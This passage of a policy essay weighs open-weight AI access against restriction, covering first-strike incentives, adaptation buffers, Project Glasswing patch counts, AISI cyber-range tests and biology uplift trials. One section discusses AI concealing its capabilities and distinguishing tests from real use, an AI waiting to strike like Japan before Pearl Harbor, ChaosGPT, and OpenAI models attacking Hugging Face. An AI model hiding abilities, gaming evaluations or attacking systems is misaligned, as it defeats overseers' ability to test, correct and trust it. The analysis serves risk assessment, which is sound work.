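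The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, so nobody can punish an attacker afterwards. Everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back risks losing everything to someone who doesn't. The author adds in the comments that the worst person is likely to move first, since decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

A large share of compute gives defenders little protection if that share can shrink quickly. Suppose an attacker starts with 1% of the world's AI capability and doubles it every month, while the defenders hold the other 99% and double theirs every six months. The attacker would catch up in about eight months. Under the strategy-stealing argument, the defenders could in principle grow just as fast, but only if they knew about the race and were willing to grow at the same reckless speed.

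The main weakness of this scenario is its assumption that the AI can hide what it builds. An AI can improve its own software quietly, but building large numbers of chips and robots takes factories, materials and electricity, which governments can look for. The post suggests underground or even off-world manufacturing, far beyond anything that exists now. It also quotes Eli Tyre, who reaches similar conclusions more systematically. In his analysis, the danger depends on the assumptions that powerful AI will lead to weapons that favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that somebody can develop these weapons cheaply or in secret. He considers these assumptions very reasonable.

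One commenter objected that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning group that gets powerful AI early could also win, by preventing anyone else from building a rival system. If such a "pivotal act" is too difficult, the commenter doubted that a villain's attack could give lasting control. The post's author agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but said a pivotal act could succeed and still be very bloody, so decent people might put it off until someone worse had acted.

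The author thinks the world could survive for a while if a few governments controlled all the superintelligent systems. The nuclear standoff has worked so far, but it has only nine participants. OpenAI's founders hoped for nearly the opposite, with powerful AI widely owned, but each additional owner is another person who might strike first.

### The danger of concentrated power

If having many owners of AI is too dangerous, ownership could be restricted to very few, but Barak's 2026 essay is largely about why that could also end badly. He describes a trade-off between control, such as limiting frontier models to governments and trusted organisations, and distribution, which spreads AI's benefits and makes it harder for anyone to dominate. A measure that reduces the risk of misuse may increase the risk that a small group takes power.

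A government needs people to carry out its orders, and some of them will leak, resign or refuse if the orders are bad enough. AI systems could replace them. Barak worries about leaders using obedient AI to target political opponents while legislatures and courts, which have adopted AI more slowly, struggle to keep up. People with the best models could also gain large political advantages.

Barak thinks that relying on AI trained to refuse to take part in a power grab is "doomed to fail". A model working on classified material often can't tell whether its task is part of something sinister, and he doesn't want AI deciding for itself when to leak secrets. He also expects strong pressure to give governments models that refuse less. Restricting access might therefore only limit who can give orders to AI that would obey any order.

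Alexander was much less worried about monopoly in 2015. He noted that people had once feared Microsoft would dominate computing, but competitors overtook it. He expected the government to break up any AI company that became too powerful. That may be a good answer to fears about a company, but it doesn't help if the government itself has the monopoly.

Concentrating advanced AI in a few hands might not prevent a first strike either. In one scenario Barak describes, a terrorist attack using AI causes a panic, and the US government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China begins its own secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other's progress, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to use it. The incentive to attack first is much the same even though only two powers have advanced AI.

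Barak wants narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. He also wants journalists, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee governments to have strong AI. Neither goal necessarily requires open weights, because a provider can offer a strong hosted model to nearly everyone and monitor its use for abuse. Barak gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer who might try an American model if the worst it could do was refuse, but would hesitate if using it could expose his plan.

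Wide access to hosted models is probably the best compromise, since it gives people much of the benefit of equal capability while keeping the weights private. It doesn't satisfy Howard, who objects that the staff of a few companies would still have the unrestricted versions. It also deters the intelligence officer only while hosted models can do something he needs that open-weight models can't. At the current lag, that advantage lasts four to eight months.

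## What a delay before wide availability is worth

Restrictions can delay a capability's spread even if they can't stop it. Many people who favour restrictions want only a year or two to prepare. The value of that time depends on how defenders use it and whether they know what they are preparing for.

### Adaptation buffers

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people can see what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

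Toner is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She objects that this can't work for long, because any given capability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

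In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling who develops and receives AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urged governments to also reduce the harm AI would cause at any given level of availability.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can keep new models private for longer, which postpones the end of the buffer. Researchers can also forecast a dangerous capability sooner, for instance by testing how much current models help people make weapons, so that preparation starts earlier.

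Bengio and colleagues call the goal of such preparation societal resilience, meaning society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For example, stronger logins help an organisation resist hacking, separated networks limit the damage, and offline backups speed up recovery. They treat resilience as an extra layer for when other safeguards fail, and Özcan and colleagues similarly want it to reinforce AI governance, not replace it.

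Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI-enabled harm. The measures also receive little funding, partly because everyone benefits from them, so no single company has much reason to pay. AISI offered up to £4 million in seed grants, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes that money will support.

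### How long people stay exposed

Suppose defenders start work when a capability first appears at the frontier and need D months to put a defence in place. If open-weight models lag the frontier by L months, attackers can use one with that capability from month L, so people are exposed for D − L months, or not at all if D is smaller than L. If D is 12, the exposure lasts eight months with a four-month lag and five months with a seven-month lag.

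When defenders start matters just as much. If they start s months after the capability appears, the exposure lasts s + D − L months. A forecast that lets them start three months early (s = −3) shortens the eight-month exposure to five months, as three more months of lag would. If nobody notices the capability for six months, the exposure grows to fourteen months.

This calculation assumes that a defence does nothing until it is complete, but most defences arrive gradually. If defenders protect systems at a steady rate over D months and the lag is L months, the average system is exposed for (D − L)² ÷ 2D months. With D = 12, that is 2.7 months at a lag of four and 1.0 at a lag of seven. The three extra months reduce exposure by about 60%, compared with just under 40% in the simpler calculation, so a short delay may be worth more than the simpler calculation suggests.

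The frontier also keeps advancing. If every new capability takes 12 months to defend against and four months to spread, defences are always a year behind the frontier while open models are only four months behind it. Defences then stay eight months behind open models indefinitely. To close that gap, defenders have to work faster than capabilities spread, or start before the capabilities appear.

### Software

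Early access to a strong model should be most useful in software, where defenders can use it to find the same flaws that attackers would exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It said such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and it wanted defenders to use them first. In June it announced access for about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

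The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software.

Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than find them. By October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, organisations had released just over 9,300 patches, or one for about every 14 flaws.

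Anthropic's public ledger gives a different count. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixes as of September out of 26,153 findings, which is under 1%. But only 2,736 of those findings had reached the ledger, and 202 is about 7% of that, so the two counts are closer than they look. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported only 217 fixes by November.

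All these figures are rough. The larger count comes from 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the earlier data and criticised the company for withholding details.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw is. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious Linux flaw that took only a four-line change to fix. Linux developers released the fix in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October, with no official update for users to install.

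Speed is becoming more important. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a simulated company network that AISI built with strong protections and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168.

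AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own.

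The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if open models lag by four to seven months, they would catch up between January and April 2027. A company that began a twelve-month security overhaul in December, when the NCSC gave its warning, would then be exposed for eight to eleven months before finishing it.

Some defences take much less than a year, though. The NCSC tells organisations to patch within hours, remove systems from the internet if they don't need to be there, and replace or disconnect those they can't patch. If a company can do without an old server, it can unplug it in an afternoon.

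### Biology

Medical defences usually take far longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast. A year later, only about half of the world's population had been fully vaccinated. If a defence takes five years, lengthening the lag from four months to seven reduces the period of exposure only from 56 months to 53.

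So the useful preparations are ones that people can start before they know which pathogen they will face. Toner's examples include broad-spectrum antivirals, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, though she stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen customers and sequences, which should take less time than developing a drug. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

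On the other hand, when a model spreads, its users don't immediately gain the skills to make a weapon. A novice still has to do the experiments, even though AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this directly. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. Four people with AI (about 5%) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the others (about 7%), so the trial found no significant difference in its primary result.

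The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but open-weight models have since caught up with those, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

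Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that can help novices make known pathogens. Based on the lag between models, it would have ended by early 2026. The trial suggests that people may have had longer, though nobody knows how much longer.

### An AI that hides what it can do

An AI that pursued goals nobody chose might conceal its abilities. Then s in the formula above would be unknown and could easily exceed L, so defenders might not start until the buffer had ended. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release can miss dangerous capabilities.

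Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. People have a lot of experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. Scott Alexander makes a similar exception in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He argues that a clever AI, like Japan before Pearl Harbor, would avoid alarming its victims until it was ready to strike.

Many safety researchers worry less about loss of control in open models than in frontier laboratories, because the laboratories are ahead. They expect a laboratory to encounter any dangerous behaviour first and warn everyone else. Alexander thinks that if closed models are aligned and open ones aren't, the closed ones will have about six months to raise the alarm and prepare. The stronger, controlled models could then help contain the weaker ones.

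Critics reply that nobody has a plan for loss of control in open models. A laboratory has commercial reasons to keep quiet about alarming behaviour, and researchers don't agree on what would count as alarming. Even after a warning, governments would struggle to stop every developer before the delay ended. Laboratories' precautions, such as monitoring a model's actions, also work only if the operator wants to stay in control. In 2023 an anonymous programmer told an early AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but somebody will probably give a stronger model the same instruction.

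The critics seem right that a warning alone isn't a plan. OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but staying silent would have been difficult because the victim was another company. An alarming result that never left the laboratory would be easier to hide. The laboratories' lead over open models also helps only if their own models are trustworthy, and Alexander concedes that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the hidden threat is a frontier model, the delay before open models catch up gives no protection against it.

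### Whether early harms will prompt restrictions in time

Alexander doesn't think AI safety advocates should fight for restrictions on open weights now. In his view, the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, often too strongly, after the first one. He therefore thinks advocates should save their political influence for threats where the first visible harm would come too late for people to respond, such as an AI takeover. He doesn't count hacking among these because, although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, he expects governments to ban open weights long before the internet collapses.

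He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most attacks by non-state groups have been inept, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective. An anthrax letter attack that would have killed one person would then kill two, and governments would panic and ban everything.

The objection Alexander takes most seriously is that AI could go from the twofold to the thousandfold stage before anyone attempts an attack, since bioterrorists seldom strike and AI is improving quickly. But he thinks AI is more likely to make attacks both more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

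It takes about nine doublings to get from twice to a thousand times as effective. At one doubling every four months, this would take three years. If attacks happen at random and average one every two years, the chance of none in that time is 22%. If effectiveness doubles every month, the period shrinks to nine months and the chance rises to 69%. Even if an attack happens, investigators might not realise that AI helped, since a model run on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with a provider.

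A ban would also leave published models in circulation. That might be tolerable if they became no more dangerous than they were when they caused the first small harm, but Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make existing models much better at hacking.

Governments would need time to agree on a ban, too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can reliably complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If open models improved at the same rate, they could complete tasks nearly six times as long after a year of negotiations.

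Events so far only partly support Alexander. Hackers have used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and no general ban followed, although the damage was presumably far smaller than he has in mind. Some developers have acted without waiting for a disaster. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. Nobody has independently verified these results, and the new model still did better than its predecessor.

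### Who gets the head start

Defenders have a head start only while they can use something attackers can't, so a buffer conflicts with giving everyone equally capable AI. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, everyone could have used the same model, but the lag for its abilities would have been zero, and people would have been exposed for the full D months. At AISI's doubling rate, a lag of four to seven months lets defenders use models that can handle hacking tasks roughly two to three times as long as those open models can handle.

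Anthropic currently gives some users more access than others, and does so openly. CNA describes three levels of access, introduced in October 2026. The first is for defensive work such as responding to attacks, and the second also allows organisations to carry out authorised test attacks. The third has the fewest restrictions and is reserved for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight systems.

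This selection may leave out defenders who need help. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that open weights let defenders build local protections and respond faster, without depending on a provider. It adds that this reduces risk only if defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that restricting a model delays only people who can't get a similar one another way. A foreign intelligence agency might steal one or distil its own, but a small hospital can't. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restricting the model gives the attackers a head start. Publishing it immediately could still be worse, because that also helps petty criminals who have no alternative.

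Commey also calculates how likely selected defenders are to benefit from early access. They must finish their protections before the model becomes public and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders complete this work at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and early access lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months. A year of early access then succeeds 11% of the time, and unlimited early access would barely improve on that. If defenders instead need about five months and attackers just over a year, six months of early access succeeds about 60% of the time. Nobody has measured these rates, so they are only illustrative, but they show why a long period of early access can be nearly worthless if defenders are slow.

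A developer could publish each model once the early-access period ends, which would make the inequality temporary for that model. But defenders would need early access to the next model as well, so the public would always be one model behind. Somebody also has to choose which defenders get early access. Anthropic and the US government choose them together for Anthropic's least restricted level. A power company in another country needs their approval, or else has to use an open-weight model that attackers can download too.
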